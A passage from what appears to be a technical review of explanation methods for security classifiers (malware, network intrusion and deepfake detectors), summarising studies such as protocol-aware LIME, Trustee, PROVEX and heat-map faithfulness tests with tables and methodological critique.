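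The choice of features matters a great deal when explaining detectors of Windows malware. EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows files, includes imported functions and the properties of each file section, but also counts of every byte value. In *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models*, Švec, Balogh and colleagues (2024) turned EMBER into a vocabulary for describing malware. They kept only the features that make sense to an expert and combined some low-level entries into more meaningful ones. They left out file size, for instance, which an attacker could exploit. The models they trained on this vocabulary gave readable descriptions of malware but were less precise than the best detectors.

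Even a readable feature can mislead an analyst. Švec and colleagues note that a program may import a function without calling it. If an explanation highlights an imported function that records keystrokes, the analyst still has to find out whether the program calls it. A report should therefore describe the feature as "imports this function" rather than "records keystrokes".

### Removing code from a program that must still run

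None of the removal tests described above required the altered program to work. A static detector never runs the file, so it can score a broken program as easily as a working one. These removal tests can help find errors in the detector, but they do not show that it would have classified a working program without the highlighted code as benign.

Removing a single feature can easily make an app inconsistent. If an app loses its permission to send text messages but keeps the code that sends them, that code will fail. If a no-op replaces an instruction that sets a value, later instructions may use an unset value. Deleting one call from a control-flow graph can make other code unreachable, so a detector that rebuilds the graph may drop much more than the analyst intended to remove.

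To claim that a file would have passed without a certain function, an analyst should therefore change the program itself. One way is to replace the function with a short substitute that returns a harmless value, rebuild the program, check in an isolated environment that it still runs, and score it again. Repeating this with a few other functions of similar size shows how much of the change in score comes from rebuilding and shortening the program. This takes time, so it suits a few disputed files better than a daily stream of alerts. For routine work, removing a permission together with the code that depends on it avoids the most obvious contradictions.

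### Explaining a benign verdict

Explanations of benign verdicts often list unremarkable features, such as the touchscreen, launcher icon and internet permission in the Drebin+ explanations. Warnecke and colleagues attributed this to the dataset, but the explanation methods may have contributed. LRP, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference, and black-box methods that only delete features assign no relevance to absent features, so they cannot show that an app is benign because it lacks permission to send text messages.

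The toy detector gives an app with only a launcher icon a score of 0.00. If the baseline is the empty app, which scores 0.05, the icon gets the entire difference of −0.05, so the app seems benign because of its icon. If the baseline is the malicious app with all three features, which scores 0.90, the Shapley values are −0.50 for not sending text messages, −0.40 for not reading the phone's ID and zero for the icon. The second explanation is much more useful to an analyst who wants to know why the detector did not raise an alarm.

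For a real detector, a suitable reference is a malicious app that otherwise resembles the one in question, or several such apps if the result depends on which one the analyst picks. Black-box methods can also be adapted by adding features as well as deleting them, which should produce more perturbations with the opposite verdict. The additions must be possible, so adding the use of a protected function also means adding the permission for it. A developer could check whether the touchscreen, icon and internet features make apps look benign by adding them to malicious apps that lack them and seeing whether the scores fall.

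FINER avoids the problem by returning an empty explanation for every file that the detector classifies as benign. He and colleagues justify this by noting that ordinary functions occur in both classes and indicate little about risk. That may be enough for an analyst who handles only alerts, but someone investigating a missed infection needs to know why the detector classified the file as benign, and should also check whether the missing features are really absent. Malware can hide its code by packing or encrypting it, and the feature extractor may then find no sign that the program will send text messages when it runs.

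## Explaining network intrusion detectors

Removing code from a malicious program can leave a program that does not run. With network traffic, a similar problem arises earlier, when the explanation is computed, because LIME and SHAP change the input and the changed input may describe traffic that no network could carry. The statistics in a flow record constrain one another, so changing them separately soon produces an impossible record.

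### Records that cannot occur

Explanation methods can query an intrusion detector with records that no real connection could produce. Suppose the packets in a TCP connection are 60 to 64 bytes long, with a mean of 62. LIME usually adds random noise to each number in such a record separately. If the noise raises the mean by 50 and lowers the maximum by 20, the new record has a mean of 112 bytes and a maximum of 44. SHAP fills in missing features from other records, so it can combine this connection's TCP flags with the protocol field of a UDP connection, although UDP has no such flags. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference passes through records whose TCP indicator is 0.5, although a real record can only have 0 or 1. A removal test can also create an impossible record if it replaces the maximum packet length with the dataset's average but keeps the old range.

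The detector will score these records anyway, and the scores can change the explanation. Consider two toy detectors that look only at whether a connection uses TCP and whether it has many SYN flags, which request the opening of a TCP connection:

| Uses TCP | Many SYN flags | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
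| no | yes (impossible) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Detectors A and B give the same score as each other to any traffic that can exist, but their Shapley values can differ. For a TCP connection with many SYN flags, compared with a baseline record that has neither feature, detector A's values are 0.40 for the protocol and 0.40 for the flags, while detector B's are zero and 0.80. The values differ only because the detectors give different scores to a record with many SYN flags but no TCP, which is impossible.

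### The protocol-aware audit

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tried to keep explanation methods away from such records. They call a record rule-valid if it obeys the arithmetic and protocol rules described earlier and each of its values is possible on its own (a duration can't be negative, for example).

Their theorem treats an explanation method as a series of requests to the detector. If every request concerns a rule-valid record, and two detectors give the same replies for all rule-valid records, then the method produces the same explanation for both. Both runs start with the same request and get the same reply, so the second request is also the same, and so on to the end. Faithfulness tests also send requests to the detector, so the result extends to them.

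The replies must include everything the method uses. Integrated Gradients uses gradients, which also depend on scores just outside the set of valid records. Two detectors can therefore give every valid record the same score but have different gradients, so equal scores alone are not enough for this method.

Staying inside the rules also doesn't determine which explanation is right. In the toy example, an analyst could repair the impossible record by clearing its SYN flags, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues' procedure would. Both detectors then score it 0.10, and both explanations assign 0.40 to each feature. The analyst could instead change the protocol to TCP. Both detectors then score the record 0.90, and both explanations assign 0.80 to the flags and zero to the protocol. Either repair removes the disagreement between the detectors, but the explanation depends on which repair the analyst chooses.

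The researchers built protocol-aware versions of four methods. Their version of LIME picks a protocol at random from the training data, draws yes-or-no and categorical features from records with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features and repairs the result. Their version of SHAP fills in missing features from benign records and, in the KernelSHAP variant, repairs each combination. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they replaced the all-zero reference with a real training record close to the decision threshold. Integrated Gradients then changes the continuous features gradually and switches the others one group at a time. Only the LIME and KernelSHAP versions repair the records they submit, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can still submit records that break the rules. Records that satisfy every rule can still be ones that no real sequence of packets would produce, and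 the study did not test for this.

The audit covered four public datasets and three types of detector: a deep neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and XGBoost (trees trained one after another, each correcting the previous ones). The table shows LIME's results, with the standard version before each arrow and the protocol-aware version after it. Overlap is the number of top features that repeated runs share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Faithfulness is the correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the change in score when the feature's average replaces its actual value.

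| Measure and dataset | Deep network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| Overlap, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Overlap, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Overlap, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |
| Faithfulness, NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
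| Faithfulness, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Faithfulness, UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the six cases in which standard LIME selected the same features on every run. In these cases, the overlap between runs of the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575, which for lists of ten would mean about seven shared features. In the other six cases, the average overlap rose from 0.31 with standard LIME to 0.58 with the protocol-aware version. The protocol-aware version was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, while the repeatability of standard LIME varied widely. Standard LIME's perfect scores are odd because the method samples at random. Reusing the same random seed would produce them, but the paper does not report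 its seeds.

The faithfulness coefficient changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the deep network. The ranking of methods for that network, by average score across the datasets, also changed. With the standard versions, the order was SHAP (0.63), Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). With the protocol-aware versions, it was SHAP (0.62), DeepLIFT (0.54), Integrated Gradients (0.43) and LIME (−0.07). SHAP stayed first and LIME last, so the change in ranking mainly matters when choosing between the two gradient-based methods.

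These results do not show that protocol-aware LIME is less faithful to the deep network. The test replaces features with their averages, which can break the rules, so both versions may have been scored on impossible records. The experiment also changed LIME's sampling and added the repair at the same time, so a third version with the new sampling but no repair is needed to show how much each contributed. The researchers did not count how many of the standard methods' requests broke a rule, which would be the most direct measure of the problem.

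The protocol-aware versions of the methods agreed with each other somewhat more than the standard versions did, with an average rank correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217. Part of that increase probably comes from giving Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the same new reference, since their rankings correlated at 0.971 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Agreement across all pairs remained low, with an average overlap of between 0.17 and 0.32 in the top five features.

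El-Mahmoud and colleagues also altered records to fool the deep network, repaired them and compared the explanations before and after. Explanations from protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients changed least, with average similarities of 0.452 and 0.413, compared with −0.023 and 0.212 for the standard versions. It is unclear whether this stability is an advantage, because a faithful explanation may need to change when the network's classification does. At one moderate attack strength, the network misclassified about half of the records it had originally classified correctly, even after they were repaired.

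### Imitating a detector with a decision tree

Valid perturbations cannot help if the detector has learned a quirk of its dataset, but a faithful explanation should expose the quirk. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that looks for such quirks. Trustee fits a decision tree to the decisions of the whole detector, producing a global surrogate model instead of an explanation of one alert.

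Trustee starts by drawing a sample of the training data, typically 30%, and training a decision tree to predict the detector's output. Wherever the tree disagrees with the detector, Trustee adds the case to the data, labeled with the detector's output, and trains again. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that agrees most often with the detector and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most cases. It repeats this procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. The repetition matters because, in one test of 50 single runs, some trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of cases.

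One detector, a convolutional network, distinguishes traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of a session, and its developers had reported nearly perfect results. A decision tree with only three questions reproduced all the network's classifications on the test data. The first question was whether byte 49 was at most 17. The non-VPN recordings included an Ethernet header at the start of each packet, but about 90% of the VPN samples did not. In the VPN samples without that header, byte 49 was the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the non-VPN traffic, it was part of the hardware address of a computer used to make the recordings.

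Jacobs and colleagues then tested the tree by overwriting the three bytes it used in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN traffic. The tree predicted that the network would now misclassify every VPN sample, but the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was still 0.955. The tree had matched the network's verdicts perfectly without identifying what the network needed, because neighbouring bytes were equally informative. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered the score to 0.856, and altering the first 128 bytes lowered it to 0.398. Some of that drop may have occurred because the scrambled headers were unlike the network's training data, which the researchers could have checked by scrambling the same number of bytes later in the session.

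A second case was a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset that includes the Heartbleed attack. Heartbleed exploits a bug that makes a server return pieces of its memory. Trustee's tree recognised the attack by a single feature, a server packet of more than about 12,000 bytes. The researchers noticed that the attack connections in the dataset also had unusual timing, because they stayed open between messages. They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the leak, and the forest detected none of them.

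This is strong evidence that the forest had learned features of the recording instead of the attack. It is also evidence against the tree as an explanation of the forest, although Jacobs and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The new attacks had packets about as large as before, so the tree's rule would still have caught them. A surrogate that agrees with the detector on 99% of familiar traffic can fail to match it on the traffic that matters most in deployment.

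The third detector, nPrintML, receives every header bit from a connection's first five packets, 4,480 features in all. Software automatically selected and tuned the model on CIC-IDS-2017. Trustee's tree relied on the packets' time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one. The attackers' machines were outside the monitored network and the benign ones inside, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. It also distinguished attacks sent from Linux, which starts the counter at 64, from those sent from Windows, which starts it at 128.

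After the researchers removed this field and other prominent ones, the retrained model still reached an F1 score of 0.990 using only the optional part of the TCP header. On traffic from a university campus, labelled with the help of a conventional rule-based system, the original model's average score was 0.282. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had learned to identify port scans by a missing second packet, but most real scans on the campus network sent one.

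Trustee works best for finding suspected flaws to test. Someone who knows the protocols has to work out what byte 49 means and design the follow-up experiment. A sensible-looking tree doesn't prove that the detector is sound, since pruning may have removed the branch with the shortcut.

### Turning an explanation into a blocking rule

In 2023, Wei, Li and colleagues presented xNIDS, which explains deep-learning detectors that read sequences of traffic and turns the explanations into rules for responding to an attack. Such a detector judges a packet partly by the traffic before it, so the explanation has to cover that traffic too. The rules are meant to specify what a firewall should block, such as an address, a port or a combination of header fields, because a firewall cannot act on a score of 0.97.

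A wrong explanation does more damage when it is turned into a blocking rule than when an analyst reads it. Even a faithful explanation can produce a bad rule. If an explanation of nPrintML correctly identified the time-to-live as the reason for an alert, a rule based on it would also block harmless packets with the same value. Before activating a generated rule, an operator should therefore test it on recent benign traffic and count how many connections it would have blocked.

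### Comparing methods on alerts and benchmarks

*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) points out that earlier work on network traffic had mostly explained conventional classifiers. The study by Kalakoti and colleagues is useful because it concerns a deep network and recent alerts from a working security team. They trained an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, on 16,000 groups of alerts, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test groups correctly. They then scored four explanation methods on 2,000 test cases:

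| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Sensitivity to small changes | Entropy | Analysts' features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 78% | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.421 | 60% | 0.362 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 64% | 0.025 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 74% | 0.177 | 2.17 | 34% |

The monotonicity measure here adds features in order of importance and checks whether their effect on the score grows accordingly. Lower values are better for sensitivity and entropy. DeepLIFT ranked first on every measure except entropy, where Integrated Gradients was slightly more concise. The two faithfulness measures gave different rankings, with Integrated Gradients last on one and second on the other.

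The last column measures plausibility as the share of the analysts' five chosen features that appear in the method's top five. The detector had roughly 40 features, so a random ranking would score about 12%, and all four methods scored clearly higher. The study also reports a related measure, the relevance of the analysts' features divided by the total relevance. It is much less informative because positive and negative values can cancel out and leave a total near zero. For DeepLIFT, the mean was 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25.

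The results do not show that DeepLIFT is the best method for intrusion detectors in general. For El-Mahmoud and colleagues' deep network, SHAP was the most faithful method with both versions, and DeepLIFT was more faithful than Integrated Gradients only in the protocol-aware versions. Warnecke and colleagues, who did not test DeepLIFT, found Integrated Gradients the most faithful for malware. The detectors, reference inputs and measures all differed, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own detector before choosing a method.

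In *E-XAI*, a broader comparison of LIME and SHAP, Arreche, Guntur and Roberts (2024) set out a framework for testing black-box explanations of intrusion detectors, both for single verdicts and for the whole model. They applied it to several models and three datasets (CIC-IDS-2017, NSL-KDD and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021), using six criteria: descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, efficiency, robustness and completeness. In a poster on *E-XAI*, Arreche (2024) concludes that the methods still need to improve on these criteria before anyone uses them in production.

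*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025), a follow-up study, applies the same criteria to white-box explanations of deep networks. Its version of descriptive accuracy leaves out the top features during both training and testing, so, like ROAR, it tests a new network. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Warnecke and colleagues' scores for descriptive accuracy.

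### The cost of explaining every verdict

In much intrusion data, a detector can easily replace one feature with others. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found this with CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 household and other connected devices. An XGBoost detector relied heavily on a feature called Number, whose median was 10 for benign traffic and 100 for attacks. These round values may reflect how the dataset was assembled, although Tolay leaves that open. Retraining without the feature lowered the F1 score by only 0.00002. As with any retraining test, this does not show whether the original detector depended on Number.

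Tolay mainly studied how long explanations take to compute. The study used TreeSHAP, a fast method for computing Shapley values that works only for decision trees, so its timings do not apply to deep networks. Explaining 5,000 verdicts took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, 5.6 seconds for a single decision tree and 701 seconds for a random forest, although all three detectors were about equally accurate. At these rates, explaining the full test set of about 3.1 million records would take roughly 15 minutes for XGBoost and 120 hours for the forest.

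The explanations that took more computation were slightly more stable. Tolay made small changes to nine traffic statistics in 100 records, keeping only changes that left the verdict the same and moved the detector's confidence by no more than 0.05. The average overlap of the top five features was 0.89 for the forest, 0.87 for the single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. The changed values stayed within each feature's usual range, but nothing kept the minimum, average and maximum in order. In a flood of identical packets, these three values are equal, so changing them separately almost always makes the record impossible.

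One way to reduce the work is to explain only the records that the detector calls attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign records, this saved about 51% of the work, but it left missed attacks unexplained because the detector had called them benign. Tolay therefore lowered the threshold for requesting an explanation until it covered about 95% of missed attacks. This reduced the saving to between 15% and 23%. On the original test set, where 95% of the records were attacks, the saving was under 3%. On most real networks, a much larger share of traffic is benign, so the saving could be much larger, provided that the detector gives most benign records a very low score.

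### Explaining events inside a computer

Some intrusion detectors monitor what happens inside a computer instead of the traffic between computers. Their input is a provenance graph, whose nodes are programs, files and network connections and whose edges are events, such as a program writing to a file. One such detector, KAIROS, uses a graph neural network to predict each event's type from earlier events. It treats events it predicts badly as suspicious, and raises an alert when enough of them accumulate around the same programs or files.

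Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, added explanations to KAIROS and tested them on a staged attack from April 2018. In the attack, a web server called nginx started a command shell, bash, which then wrote a file and contacted an outside address. For GNNExplainer, comprehensiveness was 0.82 and sufficiency was 0.15. Removing the selected events thus eliminated most of the evidence for the alert, and keeping only those events preserved most of it. The researchers also used another method, GraphMask, to rank events across a whole 15-minute window, and removed five of them one at a time:

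| Removed event | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx starts bash | 0.85 | −78% | no |
| bash writes a library file | 0.79 | −52% | no |
| bash contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | no |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | yes |
| Scheduler writes a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | yes |

The order of the drops matches the order of importance, and the two unimportant events serve as a rough control. But the test covers only one attack on one machine. Removing the first event also leaves a shell that acts without having started, which makes the provenance record impossible, as can happen with flow records. A stricter test would remove the shell and everything it did, then compare the result with removing an equally large group of ordinary events.

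GNNExplainer could also select different events depending on its random starting values, especially when several chains of events explained the alert equally well. Dhanuka and Rastogi therefore added a method that averages over many selections. For one complicated event, this method gave moderate importance to so many edges that the explanation became hard to read. In another period, the detector raised false alarms about rare but harmless maintenance, and the explanations correctly pointed to the maintenance events. An analyst could use such an explanation to dismiss the alert, or could mistake the highlighted events for confirmation of an attack.

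### Inspection and old traffic

Other papers judge explanations mainly by looking at examples. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026), a system for detecting unknown attacks, applies LIME to a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and NSL-KDD. Alzubi and Stahl found that the features LIME highlighted, such as the size of the first TCP window and the number of packets sent back, made sense. They also judged the explanations broadly consistent when they re-inspected representative cases or changed the input slightly.

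El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran standard LIME on random forests for the same two datasets and found overlaps of only 0.52 and 0.23 between repeated runs. The forests and settings were not identical, but the contrast is large enough that the overlap should be measured for *UNAD+* too. Alzubi and Stahl also take the sensible features as a sign that the forest had not learned spurious correlations, but this inference is weak because time-to-live is an ordinary network feature too. Window size, which Jacobs and colleagues found useful for telling operating systems apart, could likewise identify a machine used in the recording.

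The datasets limit even the studies that measure faithfulness. NSL-KDD is derived from traffic recorded in 1998, and CIC-IDS-2017 contains the shortcuts that Trustee exposed. An accurate explanation of a detector trained on these datasets can therefore reveal only how the recording was set up. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, classifiers trained on only about 10% of the input features typically lost less than one percentage point of F1 score. This redundancy makes tests that remove features less informative. It also means that two methods can rank different features in their top ten even though each list contains enough evidence for the verdict.

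Tolay found that 55% of the valid rows in CICIoT2023 were exact copies of others. A random split would put identical records in both the training and test data, so some explanations of test records would describe traffic that the detector had already seen. Tolay removed the copies before splitting the data. A team with a detector in use could also compute explanations on recent traffic from its own network, after checking that the detector still works there.

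## Explaining detectors of forged images, video and speech

Heat maps work best when the evidence is in a specific part of the image, but an image generator can leave its statistical trace across the whole image. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* that a heat map can then outline the right object without showing what caused the detector's decision.

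Suppose a detector divides a generated portrait into 100 patches, and each patch adds 0.01 to the score for "fake". A heat map highlights the face, which covers 30 patches. Removing the face lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.70, but removing any other 30 patches, such as part of the wall behind the person, lowers it just as much, so the drop doesn't show that the face matters more. The only faithful map for this detector is uniform, which most examiners would mistake for a malfunction. Real detectors fall between this case and a detector that relies on a single spot, so a test has to show that the highlighted region matters more than other regions of the same size.

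### Flipping the verdict

*An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models* (Gowrisankar and Thing, 2023) found a further problem with removal tests on faces. Blacking out, blurring or randomising the highlighted regions can distort a face so badly that the detector behaves unpredictably, and its accuracy on fakes can even rise. The paper proposed a flip test instead, which adds faint noise to the highlighted regions of a fake and adjusts it until the detector classifies the fake as real. If noise in those regions easily changes the classification, the regions presumably mattered to the detector.

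The noise comes from a search method called natural evolution strategies, which needs only the detector's scores. In each round it tries *n* random noise patterns *uⱼ* on the picture *x*, both added and subtracted, and estimates which direction raises the score for "real":

*g* = (1 / 2*n*σ) × Σⱼ [ *f*ᵣₑₐₗ(*x* + σ*uⱼ*) − *f*ᵣₑₐₗ(*x* − σ*uⱼ*) ] × *uⱼ*

Here σ sets the strength of the trial noise. Every pixel in the chosen regions then changes by one brightness level out of 255 in the direction given by the sign of *g*, and the next round begins. With 40 patterns per round and at most 50 rounds, testing one explanation can take about 4,000 runs of the detector.

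Gowrisankar and Thing's version of the test starts from a genuine photograph that the detector has classified correctly. It finds the regions highlighted in the explanation for that photograph, then attacks the same regions in a fake version of it. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, object that users mainly want to know why a picture was called fake. Their version attacks the regions highlighted in the explanation for the fake itself, so it also works on collections without matching originals.

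They applied it to a convolutional network trained on FaceForensics++, a public collection of 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 manipulated ones. Four programs produced the manipulations. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace a person's face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change the expression. For each program, the researchers took 1,270 frames, divided each frame into superpixels, and attacked the one, two or three superpixels that an explanation ranked highest. The table shows the detector's accuracy after attacks on the top three, so a lower figure indicates a better explanation. SOBOL is a black-box method that dims regions by varying amounts and measures how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

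| Explanation method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.432 |
| RISE | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |

LIME did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of program and number of superpixels. SHAP narrowly beat it in the other, FaceSwap with three superpixels.

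Part of LIME's lead may come from the design of the test. LIME scored exactly the superpixels that the researchers then attacked, whereas they had to average the other methods' maps within each superpixel. This averaging would put a map at a disadvantage if its highest-scoring region straddled two superpixels. The comparison also lacks an attack on randomly chosen superpixels. Noise optimised to fool a detector may succeed in many parts of a face, so it is unclear whether the drop from 0.978 to 0.686 for RISE is larger than random choice would produce.

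The flip test also differs slightly from a removal test because it shows where the detector is vulnerable to optimised noise. Adding such noise to a region can push the score towards "real" even if the region contained no evidence of forgery. Tsigos and colleagues call the change in score "sufficiency", but it measures the effect of altering the highlighted regions, so it is closer to what other researchers call comprehensiveness.

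When they ran both versions of the test on the same 150 images per program, the best method depended on the version. In the newer version, which uses an explanation of the fake, LIME came first for all four programs. In Gowrisankar and Thing's version, SOBOL came first for three programs and SHAP for NeuralTextures. On DeepFakes, LIME came first in the newer version, with an accuracy of 0.101, and last in the older one, with 0.367. An examiner who has to defend a "fake" verdict should give more weight to the newer version, because it tests the explanation on the image it explains.

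### Perturbations from a flipped copy

The same noise can also help compute an explanation. LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE all hide parts of the picture, but a face with grey or blurred patches is unlike anything in the detector's training data. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, first add faint noise to the whole picture until the detector classifies it as real. To hide a region, they then replace it with the same region from the noisy copy. The result looks almost identical to the original, but the replaced regions push the score towards "real".

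The table shows the accuracy after attacks on the top three superpixels, averaged over the four programs, and the time taken to explain one image on a high-end graphics card.

| Method | Accuracy, usual perturbations | Accuracy, flipped copy | Seconds, usual | Seconds, flipped copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.371 | 0.258 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| SOBOL | 0.472 | 0.399 | 0.4 | 16.9 |
| SHAP | 0.494 | 0.323 | 2.6 | 18.7 |
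| RISE | 0.639 | 0.639 | 1.8 | 18.8 |

LIME and SHAP improved for every program, and SOBOL improved for all but Face2Face. RISE improved for DeepFakes and NeuralTextures but got worse for the other two, so its average stayed the same.

These gains are hard to interpret because the explanation and the test use the same kind of noise. A method that learns where this noise changes the detector's score will also find the regions where the test's noise changes it. Both attacks exploit the same weaknesses of the detector, although Tsigos and colleagues argue that there is no overlap because one attack covers the whole picture and the other only selected superpixels. That difference only rules out reusing the same altered image. A removal test with a different replacement would show whether the new explanations are more faithful in general. Another useful check is whether the flipped copies resemble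 the training data, because noise that a person cannot see may still be highly unusual for the detector.

### A detector that had learned the file format

Kuturin and colleagues ran the most thorough test of heat maps for generated images, starting with a detector that had learned the wrong thing. The detector was meant to find fake photographs in reviews on an online marketplace, where a picture of a damaged product can get the buyer a refund. The team collected 169,751 genuine review photographs and made 16,776 fakes with ten image generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test data.

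Their strongest detector reached a PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.9999 on the test data. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09, the share of fakes. But the marketplace stored its photographs as WebP files, while the fakes were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the fakes in the test set to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by no more than 0.07 after the same conversion. This suggests that the conversion itself does not destroy the evidence that an image is fake, though these detectors were weak on the data to begin with.

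To fix this, the researchers converted the fakes in the training data too. The resulting intermediate detector scored 0.9976 on converted files but caught only 24.7% of fakes in their original format. It had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion program. In a small manual check, it labelled every file that had passed through that program as fake, including genuine photographs.

The successful repair was to put both classes through the same final conversion. Kuturin and colleagues had made another change at the same time, so they trained 12 detectors to measure the effect of each change separately. The shared conversion accounted for the whole average gain of 0.176. Their final detector scored 0.892 on files in their original formats.

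Even this detector is somewhat sensitive to how a file was saved. The researchers scored 3,000 pictures under eight encoding histories, and 33% crossed the threshold under at least one. An examiner can repeat this check on a disputed picture by saving it in several formats and scoring each copy. If the verdict changes, a heat map for one copy may be explaining a score that has little to do with the picture's content.

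The regions highlighted in a heat map could not have revealed the original detector's shortcut, because a file format affects the whole frame. Even a perfectly faithful map might have highlighted the product or the background, wherever compression left the clearest trace. Researchers therefore have to check the data for shortcuts before they compare explanations.

### Seventeen maps against a random one

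Kuturin and colleagues then compared 17 importance maps for the final detector with a random map. Fifteen came from explanation methods. The other two, a blob in the centre of the picture and an outline of its edges, were controls that, like the random map, did not depend on the detector. For each map, they blurred regions in order of importance and measured the average drop in the detector's raw score (AOPC).

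The researchers tested the maps on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area and on 60 that were wholly generated. The table shows each map's advantage over the random one, in bold where the 95% interval excludes zero. "Region ensemble" is their own combination of three superpixel-based maps. "Pool decomposition", also theirs, divides up the step at which the network merges information from all parts of the picture. Attention rollout multiplies, layer by layer, the weights a transformer network uses to pass information between patches.

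| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | **+0.177** | **+0.106** | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** | 2.2 |
| Region ensemble | **+0.155** | **+0.059** | 12.4 |
| SmoothGrad | **+0.128** | **+0.069** | 9.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** | 1.0 |
| Pool decomposition | **+0.045** | **+0.052** | 0.1 |
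| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | **−0.042** | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.2 |
| Centre blob (control) | +0.037 | **−0.058** | 0.04 |
| Edge outline (control) | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.3 |

Of the 17 maps, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 did on generated ones. Chance alone would produce about one success in these 34 comparisons, too few to explain the 20 observed. The smaller advantages on generated photographs fit the idea that their traces are more spread out, although the sample of 60 was also small.

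No variant of Grad-CAM showed a clear advantage on either set, and standard Grad-CAM did worse than random on generated photographs. These results matter because Grad-CAM is common in work on deepfakes, but they may not hold for convolutional detectors. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whereas the final detector is a transformer, so adapting the method requires choosing which layer to use and how to arrange the patches in a grid.

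The shape of the maps may also have affected the results. The highest-ranked patches are scattered in a random map, but form one or two solid areas in the centre blob and most Grad-CAM maps. A random blob of similar shape would be a fairer control for these maps.

The high rankings of occlusion and RISE also call for some caution. Occlusion computes its map by blurring patches, and the test scores maps the same way, so it may favour occlusion. The figures for edited photographs are averages over all 200, although the detector flagged only 75 of them as fake. An examiner would normally see a map only for a flagged picture, so separate results for those 75 would be more useful.

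A map that ranks regions well may still have misleading numbers. In a separate run on 184 images, Kuturin and colleagues measured infidelity, or how badly a map predicts changes in the score. Integrated Gradients scored 3.31 and Grad-CAM 2.14, both worse than the controls at 1.1 to 1.2. In the same run, faint noise almost completely changed how the gradient methods ranked pixels by importance. Integrated Gradients may therefore help an examiner find regions that matter to the detector, but the examiner shouldn't report its values as the amounts those regions contributed.

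### Finding the edit and explaining the verdict

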